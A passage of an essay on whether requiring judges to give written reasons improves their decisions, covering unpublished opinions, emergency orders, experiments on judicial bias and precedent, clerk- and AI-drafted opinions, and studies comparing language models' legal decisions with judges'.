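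Liu also thought the promise of readers may have been too weak to matter. The readers were students, and the judges were anonymous, so the judges had nothing at stake except the reputation of judges from their province. The notice came at the end of the case file, after both sides' arguments, when many judges were probably already leaning one way. Lerner and Tetlock's review gives little reason to expect such a late warning to have much effect. A judge whose name is on the opinion, and whose superiors will read it, has much more at stake.

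### Opinions that courts do not publish

Many American appeal courts decide which of their opinions to publish. Milner traces the practice to the early twentieth century, when lawyers complained that there were too many reported cases for anyone to master, search or store. Courts began to print some opinions in bound volumes and give others only to the parties. Many courts also prohibited lawyers from citing the unpublished opinions, which judges believed they could write faster.

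By the early 2000s, lawyers were asking whether it was fair to let judges choose which of their decisions became precedents. A federal rule now allows lawyers to cite any federal appeal opinion issued in 2007 or later, but it does not require courts to treat every opinion as a precedent. Federal courts put their "unpublished" opinions online, so the label mostly means that the court does not regard the opinion as a precedent and has probably kept it short.

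Some opinions are very short. McAlister's *Downright Indifference* (2020) examined one week's decisions from the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and its neighbours. The court rejected 68 appeals by people without lawyers and vacated the judgment in another, but only 21 of these 69 decisions showed any independent reasoning. In the other 48, the court adopted the trial judge's reasons or said that it had found no error. The judges may have studied those files carefully, but the people who lost could not tell that from the decisions.

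Comparing published decisions with unpublished ones is the obvious way to measure the effect of publication. When Liu designed his experiment in 2016, he believed nobody had tested the theory empirically, and he could cite only anecdotal evidence that unpublished opinions were worse.

Even a large comparison would be hard to interpret, because courts do not choose cases for publication at random. Martineau's *Restrictions on Publication and Citation of Judicial Opinions* describes rules that reserve full opinions for cases that make or change law, criticise existing law, resolve a conflict between authorities or raise a legal issue of continuing public interest. The remaining cases are easier on average, and many of the litigants have no lawyer to find their best argument.

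If higher courts overturned fewer unpublished decisions than published ones, it might be because the cases were easy, the losers could not afford another appeal, or the higher court saw no point in hearing a case that set no precedent. If the unpublished decisions looked worse, it might be because judges had spent hours on them instead of the weeks Wald described.

Statistical controls for the subject of the case or the type of litigant would not fully solve the problem, because a judge chooses whether to publish after seeing the case and could use a short unpublished ruling for a result he would find hard to defend. A court could avoid this by choosing some cases for publication at random before judges decide them. Researchers might also learn something by comparing similar cases decided before and after a change in the publication rules.

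Milner rejects the usual arguments for writing less, including the claim that a court which only corrects errors has little to explain. But she thinks a short opinion that responds to the parties can be better than a longer one assembled from a template.

### Emergency orders without reasons

The US Supreme Court often gives no reasons when it acts on its emergency docket, where a party can ask for a quick and supposedly temporary order, such as one that lets the government apply a policy while a legal challenge continues. The justices see limited written argument and rarely hear oral argument. Wegman (2026) writes in *Dragging the Supreme Court Out of the Shadows* that for most of its history the docket dealt almost entirely with urgent matters, such as requests to halt an execution. Critics call it the shadow docket, a name some justices consider unfair.

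In *A Troubling Milestone*, an analysis for the news organisation ProPublica, Morales (2026) counted 63 emergency orders in the term that ended in October 2025, compared with 56 decisions in argued cases. Emergency orders had never outnumbered argued decisions before. The Trump administration made 32 emergency requests in 2025, while the Bush and Obama administrations together made eight in 16 years.

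*Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (Bannon, 2026) reports that the court sided with the administration in 80 per cent of its emergency rulings. The government chooses which of its defeats to take to the justices, and can pick those they are most likely to reverse, so this figure does not show that the lack of reasons made the decisions worse or more partisan.

The justices disagree about how much they should explain. In *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that a written opinion early in a case can have a "lock-in effect". Lower courts may treat the justices' first impression as the answer before the justices have seen the full case. Tetlock's experiment suggests that justices who publish their first impressions might also put their later effort into defending them. But an unexplained vote may commit them to some extent too.

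Justice Elena Kagan made the opposing case in her dissent in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025). The majority let the president remove three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, relying on an earlier emergency order about two other agencies. It said that such orders do not settle the law but should guide courts in similar cases. Kagan objected that the majority had barely explained the earlier order either, and was now using one poorly reasoned order to support another.

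Her objection is strong because the majority wanted lower courts to follow its emergency orders. On Horty's model, a result given without reasons binds later judges only in cases at least as strong for the side that won. Agencies differ in many ways, and a judge who has little more than the result must guess which differences the justices would consider important. Kavanaugh's argument for silence is stronger if an order affects only the parties.

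### Judges who write less because people will read it

In 2014, China's Supreme People's Court set up a website, China Judgments Online, to make almost every judgment in the country public. Readers soon complained about the judgments' quality. According to China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment* (2019), many judgments were two or three pages long and consisted mostly of extracts from the parties' documents and a list of evidence. The judge then stated conclusions in a single paragraph, often without explaining them. Some judges copied earlier judgments and changed little except the names and sums of money.

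In June 2018, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance telling judges to explain their findings and legal reasoning more carefully. It also arranged to circulate good judgments as models and publicly criticise bad ones. China Justice Observer doubted that judges had time to improve their judgments, because lawsuits were increasing so quickly that many judges already worked overtime.

Its account suggests that readers can affect judges in opposite ways. Before the website existed, hardly anyone except the parties saw a judgment, and some judges took little care over the writing. But many judges also believed that the more they wrote, the more easily the parties and the appeal court could find mistakes, so they wrote as little as possible. These observations come from people who had read many judgments at work, and no figures accompany them. They also do not show that the website made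 judgments shorter, since judges already had reason to fear an appeal court before the website existed.

Still, this incentive could affect judges anywhere, because publishing a detailed opinion exposes them to criticism that a vague one might avoid. English and Canadian appeal courts reduce the advantage of vagueness by treating inadequate reasons as an error in themselves. Chinese courts now put far fewer judgments online than they did at the website's peak.

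### The case for sometimes giving no reasons

Cohen (2015), in *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons*, compares American and European courts and argues that judges must balance the benefits of giving reasons against guidance, sincerity and efficiency. Giving reasons can reduce efficiency because a judge who spends a week explaining one decision keeps other litigants waiting. It can also make opinions less sincere, for example when three judges agree on the result for different reasons and sign a compromise that none of them fully believes. Such an opinion may also give poor guidance, because later courts cannot tell which of its reasons mattered.

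Cohen thinks common law countries and the civil law countries of continental Europe, which rely more heavily on legal codes, are coming to handle this conflict in similar ways. The US Supreme Court's emergency orders have prompted other scholars to ask the same question. *Within the Sound of Silence* challenges the assumption that reasons are always desirable, but takes no position on whether the orders are legitimate.

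In a separate article that draws on research in a French administrative court, Cohen concluded that giving reasons rarely guarantees any particular benefit. How much power people gain from the reasons they receive depends on how judges understand the task of giving reasons, which in turn depends on the social organisation of the court.

Some of the drawbacks Cohen describes come from writing reasons down, and others from having readers. Even a private explanation takes time, but a judge has less motive to be insincere if nobody else will read it. Liu suggested using this difference in jury trials by having jurors write down their reasons before discussing the case, with nobody ever revealing what they wrote. Jurors might then think more carefully without worrying about how they sounded, although nobody else could find the mistakes in their reasoning.

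## When the written reasons are not what decided the case

Readers of a published opinion can look for mistakes in its stated reasons, but they have little chance of finding a mistake in something the judge left out, even if that factor decided the case.

### Reaching a decision and justifying it

In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, admitted in a law journal that he decided cases by hunch. According to *First the Hunch, Then the Law*, an essay by the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, he studied the record, let his imagination roam and waited for an "intuitive flash of understanding". He looked for supporting statutes and precedents only after he had reached his conclusion.

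The American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom thought sceptics made too much of such confessions. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), he distinguished how a judge reaches a conclusion from how he justifies it. A chemist may first think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but other chemists will accept it only if it explains their experimental results. Similarly, a judge can start with a hunch and still have good legal grounds for his decision.

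On this view, the duty to justify a decision can constrain a judge even if the justification did not cause the decision. A judge who feels that the plaintiff should win, but can't find a respectable ground for it, has to give up the hunch. Rubin described judges doing this when they could not write an opinion that supported the hunch. Similarly, an employee doesn't buy lunch because of the receipt, but having to hand in receipts stops him from claiming for lunches he never bought.

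The duty to justify a decision constrains a judge less when he could justify more results. If the law clearly favours one side, his private motives hardly matter. But if he could write a respectable opinion for either side, as Posner thought was true of many civil appeals, the duty leaves him free to choose on other grounds. Judges also have no independent test of their hunches, as chemists do in experiments that can fail however much they want them to succeed. The judge who had the hunch also decides whether his reasons for it are good enough.

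### Two generals

The experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn found no effect from a weak precedent also produced evidence about what judges leave out of their written reasons. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

The defendant had been the most senior officer in the army of a country bordering Bosnia. He had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The only legal question on appeal was whether he was guilty only if he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not done so.

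Spamann and Klöhn randomly assigned each judge one of two defendants. One was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who had told the court that his only regret about the war was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. The other was Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and had helped lead a reconciliation commission. A court may consider remorse when choosing a sentence, but remorse has no bearing on what aiding and abetting means.

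The experimenters also varied the precedent. One earlier decision hurt the defendant by rejecting the need for specific direction, but it concerned an officer in the same army as the men who committed the crimes. The other helped him because it included specific direction in a definition of aiding and abetting, though it did so only in passing. The totals below come from the judges' individual decisions in Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix*.

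| Defendant | Convictions upheld, precedent against him | Convictions upheld, precedent for him |
|---|---|---|
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 4 of 11 | 3 of 6 |

Judges upheld Vuković's conviction 13 times out of 15 and Horvat's 7 times out of 17, a gap of 45 percentage points that chance would produce less than once in a hundred experiments. The precedent made no detectable difference. Judges upheld 64 per cent of convictions when it favoured the defendant and 61 per cent when it did not. Law professors surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character.

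Three of the judges seem to have entered the wrong verdict, because their reasons support the opposite one. Correcting these entries narrows the gap between the defendants only slightly, to 40 points.

In their written reasons, the judges discussed the statute and the danger of making it a crime to supply an ally, and twenty of them mentioned the precedent. Spamann and Klöhn report that none mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics. One judge came close by mentioning Horvat's remorse, but gave it no weight, upholding his conviction "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

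No single set of reasons looks biased. In Vuković's case, one judge dismissed the precedent that helped him because its statement about specific direction was dicta, meaning remarks not necessary to the earlier decision. Another judge, given the precedent that hurt him, acknowledged that its statement was also dicta but proposed to make it binding law. Both positions are respectable. All five judges who discussed the unfavourable precedent in Vuković's case followed it, while three of the six who discussed it in Horvat's case avoided following it. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest how an unstated influence could affect the way judges use a precedent they openly discuss.

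The judges knew from the start that they would have to give reasons, but they were asked only for a short summary after they had decided. Liu's experiments suggest that this order matters. Spamann and Klöhn also had no comparison group of judges who gave no reasons, so they could not tell whether expecting to write reasons had reduced the judges' bias.

Later studies suggest that 45 points is too high an estimate. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, combined the American results with those from six other countries, covering 299 judges in all. The gap between the defendants fell to nine points, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about six times in a hundred. The estimated effect of precedent was five or six points. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges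 a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

The result also does not apply to everyone with legal training. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared the federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. Unlike the judges' decisions, the students' decisions followed the law and were not strongly associated with sympathy.

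The case was also unusually open. The real tribunal acquitted the general on whom the experimenters modelled the defendant, and a different panel of its judges rejected the reasoning behind the acquittal less than a year later. Spamann and colleagues acknowledge that a clear precedent from a higher court controls decisions. Since the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage in 2015, every American court has respected that ruling. The duty to justify a decision probably constrains judges much more when there is such a precedent than it did in the generals' appeal.

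### A precedent that judges followed without mentioning it

The American judges wrote about a precedent that had no visible effect on them, and judges in China did almost the reverse. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment, and even the few "Guiding Cases" it selects and edits may appear only in the reasoning. Most Chinese judges tell researchers that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their decisions.

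In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave the generals' appeal to 48 judges in Hangzhou. They used the same two weak precedents and added a strong one, the tribunal's real acquittal with the names and some facts changed. The man acquitted in that case had done exactly what the defendant had done, so a judge who followed it would have to acquit.

Six of the ten judges who received the strong precedent reversed the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 per cent of those who received the weak precedents. On average, the judges spent almost three minutes reading the precedent and less than one minute on the statute, and about two thirds opened the precedent first. Yet only 14 of the 48 judges (29 per cent) mentioned it in their reasons. When Liu and colleagues left those 14 out of the analysis, the effect of the strong precedent was practically unchanged, so it had influenced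 judges who wrote nothing about it.

Liu and colleagues describe this as the exact opposite of the American result. That is true of what the judges wrote, but less fair as a description of what influenced them. The American judges never saw the strong precedent, and the Chinese judges, like the American ones, made little distinction between the two weak ones. The Chinese judges were also like the Americans in being harder on the unsympathetic general. They upheld 87 per cent of Vuković's convictions and 64 per cent of Horvat's, although a gap that size in so small a sample could be chance.

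Judges in both countries wrote the kind of reasons their profession expects, whatever had actually persuaded them. Those reasons are supposed to include precedent in the United States but not in China. The Chinese judges had no need to be ashamed of being influenced by precedent, since there is a good case for treating similar defendants alike. But leaving it out of their opinions hurts the losing side, because a prosecutor who does not know that an earlier acquittal persuaded the judge cannot argue that the earlier case was different or wrongly decided.

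### Legal terms that can support either result

A judge who rules against a defendant out of dislike can't write that in the opinion, so he needs a legal reason for the result. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) first confirmed, in experiments with serving Chinese judges, that legally irrelevant facts can influence decisions. They then examined how the judges justified those decisions.

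The judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the result, or adjusted their view of whether a law applied. They decided whether one event had caused another, or whether somebody could have foreseen it, based on which answer the result required. They also drew different conclusions from the same facts.

Two of the American judges who acquitted Horvat may have done something similar. Both found that his help had not contributed substantially to the crimes, and neither relied on the disputed rule about specific direction. Yet Spamann had told the law professors in his survey that the substantial contribution was undisputed, and no judge in Vuković's case found it lacking. The two judges may have reached their finding honestly in the time they had, and two examples are too few to tell. But "substantial" has no fixed threshold, so a judge can find the same help substantial or not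 without stating anything false.

Liu and Li concluded that detailed reasons may not guarantee that a court is being open or deserves trust. An appeal court would have trouble detecting these techniques, because under *English* reasons are adequate if the losing party can see why he lost. A judgment can meet that test by telling a defendant that his conduct foreseeably caused the damage.

Still, the judges needed a legal term that was open to interpretation. A 15-year time limit, like the one the tenant relied on in *Ruiz Torija*, leaves much less room for interpretation than a word such as "substantial" or "foreseeable". The experiments therefore support Wasserstrom's view that justification constrains judges, but suggest that it constrains them least where the law relies on broad standards.

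### How arguments come to agree with the verdict

A judge can be biased without knowing it or trying to hide it, as the legal scholar Dan Simon has found. In 1999 he and the psychologist Keith Holyoak reported experiments in which people's views of the separate arguments in a case shifted until they supported the verdict.

The participants decided a dispute between a company, Quest, and an investor, Smith, who had posted a damaging message about the company on an internet bulletin board. The case raised several largely unrelated questions, including whether Smith had acted from malice and whether the law should treat a bulletin board like a newspaper or like a telephone system.

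Before reading the case, participants gave their views on these questions in short, unrelated scenarios. Their answers were largely independent, so someone's view about newspapers was little guide to their other views. When they answered again after deciding the case, they tended to favour the position of the side they had found for on every question. The participants split fairly evenly between Quest and Smith, but most were very confident in their verdicts.

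In Simon's model of these coherence shifts, arguments and verdicts influence each other. Each argument makes one verdict more attractive, and as a verdict becomes more attractive, the arguments for it seem stronger and the arguments against it weaker. This continues until nearly everything a person accepts supports the same verdict. In the experiments, the shift began before participants had committed to a verdict. Changing the information about Smith's motives could also alter their views on the other questions, even though motives have nothing to do with whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper.

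If judges' minds work this way, a judge who disliked Vuković could have come to see the precedent against him as more authoritative. The judge would then have reported his opinion of the precedent accurately. This is only one possible explanation of the American result, because Spamann and Klöhn did not ask the judges what they thought of the arguments before the judges learned about the defendant.

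Coherence shifts would also help explain why opinions in difficult cases often make the case look easy. A judge can begin by seeing strong arguments on both sides and end up sincerely believing that one side had hardly any. Since the shift begins before the verdict, writing the reasons before deciding may not prevent it. Simon later found that asking people to consider seriously how the other side might be right made the shifts smaller, which agrees with the earlier experiments on considering the opposite.

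Most of this research used students, and it does not show that the verdicts were wrong. People may need to simplify a complicated case to decide it at all. But the research does mean that an honest judge could still be rationalising.

### Whether judges must believe their reasons

Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether judges have a duty to give reasons they believe. David Shapiro defended this duty in a 1987 article, "In Defense of Judicial Candor". According to Fallon's *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017), Shapiro mostly meant that a judge should not write or support a statement he does not believe. But he also praised judges who admitted that a case was difficult and that the other side had strong arguments, which is a much more demanding standard.

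Some scholars reject even the narrow duty. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman 2008) lists their arguments. A judge may need to hide his real grounds to win a colleague's vote, keep legal doctrine coherent, or persuade the public to obey an unpopular ruling. He may also want to avoid announcing that the court had to sacrifice one basic value to another, or adding another separate opinion to a case.

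Schwartzman replies that a court owes the losing party a justification they could in principle understand and accept, because it uses the power of the state against them. The losing party can judge whether the justification is sound only if the court publishes it. If the judge does not believe the published reasons, nobody has had a chance to examine the actual grounds for the decision. Schwartzman accepts that a judge might be right to lie in an extraordinary case, but he doesn't think the ordinary duty to be honest depends on whether honesty produces good results.

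He separates sincerity from candour. A sincere judge believes what he writes, and a candid judge also discloses enough of his thinking. If a judge thinks either of two reasons would be enough to decide an appeal, but mentions only the one his colleagues prefer, he has been sincere, but people disagree about whether he has been candid.

Schwartzman adds in a footnote that sincerity depends on what a person thinks he believes, so someone who is mistaken about his own mind is not lying. By this standard, all the federal judges in the experiment and the participants who decided Smith's case could have been sincere. A duty of sincerity forbids deliberate deception, but it cannot make a judge disclose an influence he has not noticed.

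Fallon proposes a minimal obligation and a much more demanding ideal. To meet the obligation, judges must advance only arguments they consider valid, must not deliberately mislead, and must try to make their reasoning intelligible. Failing to do so is seriously wrong. The ideal includes disclosing the moral and policy judgments that motivated them and searching hard for weaknesses in their own arguments. In Fallon's example, a judge writes only that the plaintiff wins because *Marbury v. Madison*, a famous precedent, requires it. If she believes this, she has normally met her obligation, though she falls far short of the ideal.

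Fallon once thought that judges who kept quiet about such motives had breached their duty, but he changed his mind. Under his later position, judges must not lie, but searching for their own moral assumptions is an ideal rather than an obligation. This is easier to enforce, since courts could hardly function if every incomplete explanation counted as misconduct. But the search is the part most likely to improve decisions, because a judge who has to do it might find an assumption he can't defend.

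Scott Altman, whose 1990 article Schwartzman discusses, argued that too much self-examination could make judges worse. Many judges overestimate how much legal rules determine their decisions, and this makes them show restraint. A judge who discovered how much freedom he had might start to use it. The argument would be hard to test, and assumes that the restraint is real even though it rests on a partly false belief.

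An insincere reason can also do damage in later cases, because other courts will apply it even though the judge who wrote it never seriously considered whether it was right.

### Reasons written by someone else

Many American judges have law clerks write the first draft of their opinions. The clerks are usually recent graduates who stay for a year or two. The judge often tells the clerk which side should win before the clerk starts writing. The judge then edits the draft, and may change a great deal or almost nothing.

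This could weaken any benefit that comes from writing. Liu tested a similar arrangement in his 2018 article and found that judges who delegated the writing of reasons became more biased. Writing reasons before deciding had the opposite effect. Delegation probably increases bias because a judge who expects someone else to find the reasons can follow his first reaction without asking whether he could defend it.

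The experiment simplifies what happens in a judge's chambers, where a good clerk can object. A clerk who cannot write an opinion that justifies the decision can tell the judge. The clerk may also have more time than the judge to read the record. This check depends on whether a graduate in a first job feels able to tell an experienced judge that the decision is wrong, and on whether the judge wants to hear it.

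Editing may even have an advantage over writing. Trouche and Mercier's experiments showed that people are more critical of an argument when they think it is someone else's, so a judge might notice a gap in a clerk's draft that he would have missed in his own. But the draft supports a conclusion the judge has already chosen. If he reads it as a defence of his own position rather than as the clerk's argument, he probably won't be more critical.

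Some judges have taken their reasons from the winning party. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), an American trial judge announced that a woman had won her discrimination claim and asked her lawyer to draft the detailed findings. The US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but held that the findings were still the court's own. In the English case of *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), about 94 per cent of the words in the judgment came from the winning barrister's closing submissions. The Court of Appeal strongly disapproved but upheld the decision, because the judge had added enough to show that he had considered the other side's case.

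The Supreme Court of Canada faced the same problem that year in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital*, a case about a baby who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge had copied 321 of his 368 paragraphs from the family's submissions. The court held that copying alone does not make a decision invalid. A party who objects must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues.

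This rule is defensible because judges have always borrowed phrases, and a judge who has thought carefully and agrees with a well-written submission gains nothing by paraphrasing it. The rule protects litigants against a judge who did not think at all, but it doesn't give them the benefit that judges claim for writing, because a judge who copies an argument doesn't have to reconstruct it and so is less likely to notice a missing step.

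### Opinions drafted with AI

A judge can now get a draft from a language model in minutes. In 2023 Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the answer in a judgment. According to Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Birss explained that he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same paragraph himself. He was using the model to save typing, so it mattered little who wrote the words.

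*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) reports a survey of a random sample of American federal judges. Only 1.8 per cent said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents for filing, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). In answer to another question, 4.5 per cent said they used it to inform decisions, and 1.8 per cent to make them. These percentages probably represent only a few people, and use may have grown since the survey appeared in March 2026.

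Judges may also receive AI-written text without asking for it. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that about a third of the judges surveyed permitted or encouraged AI in their chambers, about a fifth formally prohibited it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued a flawed opinion in June 2025 and later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used generative AI. Neals then banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The article also reports that other judges and law professors argued that courts had more to gain by embracing AI.

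In *AI in Chambers* (2025), Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, sets out a detailed method for judges who use AI. He tells them to begin without it, by reading the briefs and the record and working out the direction of the analysis. The model then writes a neutral summary of both sides' arguments. The judge tests it by asking for the strongest argument supporting the trial court's ruling, then for the best counterargument. Once the judge settles on a position, the model drafts an opinion that grants or denies the appeal for reasons the judge supplies. The model later checks whether the draft answers every error the losing party alleged, and a human checks the citations and the record.

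Schlegel's rule is that AI "cannot decide for us". His method protects the judge's authority over the result, and its early steps could improve the decision, since the judge sees the best case for each side before choosing. But it also makes the judge decide before the opinion is written. The judge then gives the model a position and some reasons, and the model turns them into an opinion. If the reasons don't fully support the result, a capable model may fill the gap with a plausible sentence, and the judge won't discover the gap by trying and failing to write the opinion himself.

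A clerk who can't make an argument work may complain or hand in a bad draft, and either would warn the judge. A model can write a fluent opinion for either side equally readily, so its opinion is very weak evidence that the decision is sound. Judges could make use of this ability by asking for both opinions before they decide, although they would only be reading the reasons for each side, not writing them as Liu's judges did.

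The best argument for AI drafting concerns the appeals that judges now decide in a few sentences. A model could help a hurried judge find an argument he had overlooked and explain why it fails. Judges might also use the time saved on routine passages to work on the hard ones. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, some of the judges whom the National Center for State Courts identified as early adopters use AI to help with written work, but they insisted that it should only speed up certain tasks.

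That benefit depends on how judges use the time. A court under pressure to clear its backlog may use it to decide more cases, with longer opinions that judges have given no more thought. The losing parties would have more to read and would find it harder to tell whether a judge had considered their arguments.

Avery raises a different objection, which would apply even to excellent AI drafts. He asks whether a text that a machine wrote or substantially shaped can have the authority of law, since that authority may depend on people deliberating and taking responsibility for the outcome. He also cites evidence that the public gives law less authority when a machine wrote it. A judge who signs the draft does take formal responsibility for it, as the judges in *Crinion* and *Cojocaru* did for the paragraphs they copied.

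Lawyers can catch an invented citation by looking it up, and in Judge Neals's case they alerted him to the errors. But they have no similar way to tell whether he thought through a correct, well-written paragraph before signing it.

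## What happens when language models must give reasons and follow precedents

A language model can write up a judge's decision, or it can decide the case itself and give its own reasons. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether having to give reasons changes what a model decides. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The experiments used short descriptions of cases with some tension between the legal rule and justice.

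Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Unlike people, the models also did not try to balance law against justice. When Katz and Zamir told a model to follow the law, it largely ignored justice in both its decisions and its reasoning, and when they told it to decide by justice, it disregarded the legal rules.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and the other two models date from the first half of 2025, so current models may behave differently. The large number of decisions makes the results precise only for these three models.

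The models may have had no bias for the reasons to correct. Writing reasons helped Liu's judges ignore a bribe, but only because the bribe had swayed the judges who did not write them. Similarly, a model that already follows the rule nearly every time cannot follow it much more closely. But this explains only part of the result, because writing reasons could also have moved the models away from the rule. A judge who has to explain why a rule should apply in a hard case may notice how harsh the outcome is. The models had plenty of room to move away from the rule, but they hardly did.

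Some of the models may also have been reasoning without being asked. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can write a chain of thought before they answer, so asking them for reasons may only have added a second explanation. This doesn't apply to GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage.

A third possibility is that the reasons did not affect the decisions. The instruction to follow the law, or to do justice, may have determined the decision, and the model may then have written reasons to match. This fits the finding that changing the instruction reversed both the decisions and the reasoning. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to compare the same model with and without reasoning, on a task where it is known to make mistakes.

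The small effect of precedents is easier to defend, because the precedents Katz and Zamir gave people in their earlier study would not bind anyone under Horty's model. A decision-maker could ignore them and still be consistent.

### The generals' appeal again

Other researchers have found that models do respond to precedent. In *Judge AI* (2026), Eric Posner, a law professor and the son of Judge Posner, worked with the independent researcher Shivam Saran to repeat the experiment in which federal judges decided the appeal of a likeable or an unlikeable general. They gave the same materials to GPT-4o, which followed the precedent and disregarded the general's character, whereas the judges had done the reverse.

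GPT-4o behaved more like the law students in a later version of the experiment. It followed precedent in over 90 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent for the students, according to Mousicos (2025), in *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy*, a report for the technology site Tech.co. Posner and Saran got broadly similar results with many other models.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Neither worked. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited. Similar prompts did make Katz and Zamir's models somewhat less rigid.

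GPT-4o was right to ignore the general's character, but it is less clear that it should have followed the precedents. Both were weak, and a careful lawyer could have declined to follow either. Linna and Linna (2025) argue in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that an AI judge must be able to distinguish the binding part of an earlier decision from incidental remarks. A model that follows whichever precedent it receives has not shown that it can do this.

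Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have learned its style of judging from the "official story" told by judges and commentators, in which judges follow the law and do not make it. They also suggest that developers have built respect for the rule of law into the model. The first suggestion is plausible because a model trained on opinions like those the federal judges wrote in the generals' appeal would learn to decide by the considerations judges mention, not the ones they leave out.

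### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Critics objected that a war-crimes appeal is very different from a judge's ordinary work. In response, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, on the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges.

Beatrice Parker was badly injured while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. The court had valued her pain, suffering and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, and Rodgers would have to pay roughly half himself. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

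The answer depended on which court heard the case. Wyoming courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which, according to the legal materials, was the state where both friends lived. If the accident happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, for example, a Wyoming judge should have capped the damages, but a South Dakota judge should not have.

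Klerman and Spamann made eight versions of the case. They varied the court, swapped the place of the accident with the friends' home state, and changed which of the two friends was more sympathetic through details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer.

The judges chose the law that the experiment treated as correct 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic friend. Posner and Saran found no invented material or logical errors in GPT-5's explanations.

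The 52 per cent figure may be unfair to the judges. South Dakota's test gives them some discretion, so a judge who thought the place of the accident mattered more than the friends' home was not necessarily wrong. The Wyoming rule allows much less discretion, yet Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that judges followed the law more closely under it. Some of the judges also made plain mistakes of fact or law, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

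Posner does not conclude that GPT-5 would make the better judge. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He and Saran suggest that judges who depart from a rule for the sake of justice may help the law develop and keep it acceptable to the public. In related research that Katz describes in *AI and the Law*, people sometimes gave up a contractual right, or shared a loss, when the other party was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

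The accident experiment varied the law and the facts but not whether the decision-maker had to give reasons, so it can't show how much giving reasons contributed to GPT-5's success. The results for other models are weak evidence that reasoning helps. The newest reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, followed the law most closely. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that don't write a chain of thought first, and they did only slightly worse. But newer models also differ in their training, which may explain some or all of the improvement.

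### Reasons before the answer and after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution that depends on all the tokens before it (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, *Large Legal Fictions*, 2024). So it matters whether the model writes the answer or the reasons first.

Let *q* be the question with its instructions, *a* the answer and *r* the reasons. If the model answers first, the probability that it writes a particular answer and a particular set of reasons is

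P(*a* | *q*) × P(*r* | *q*, *a*).

The first term is the probability of the answer given the question, and it does not contain *r*. The model has already written the answer before it starts on the reasons, so they cannot change it. If the model writes its reasons first, the probability is

P(*r* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *r*),

and the answer can now depend on the reasons.

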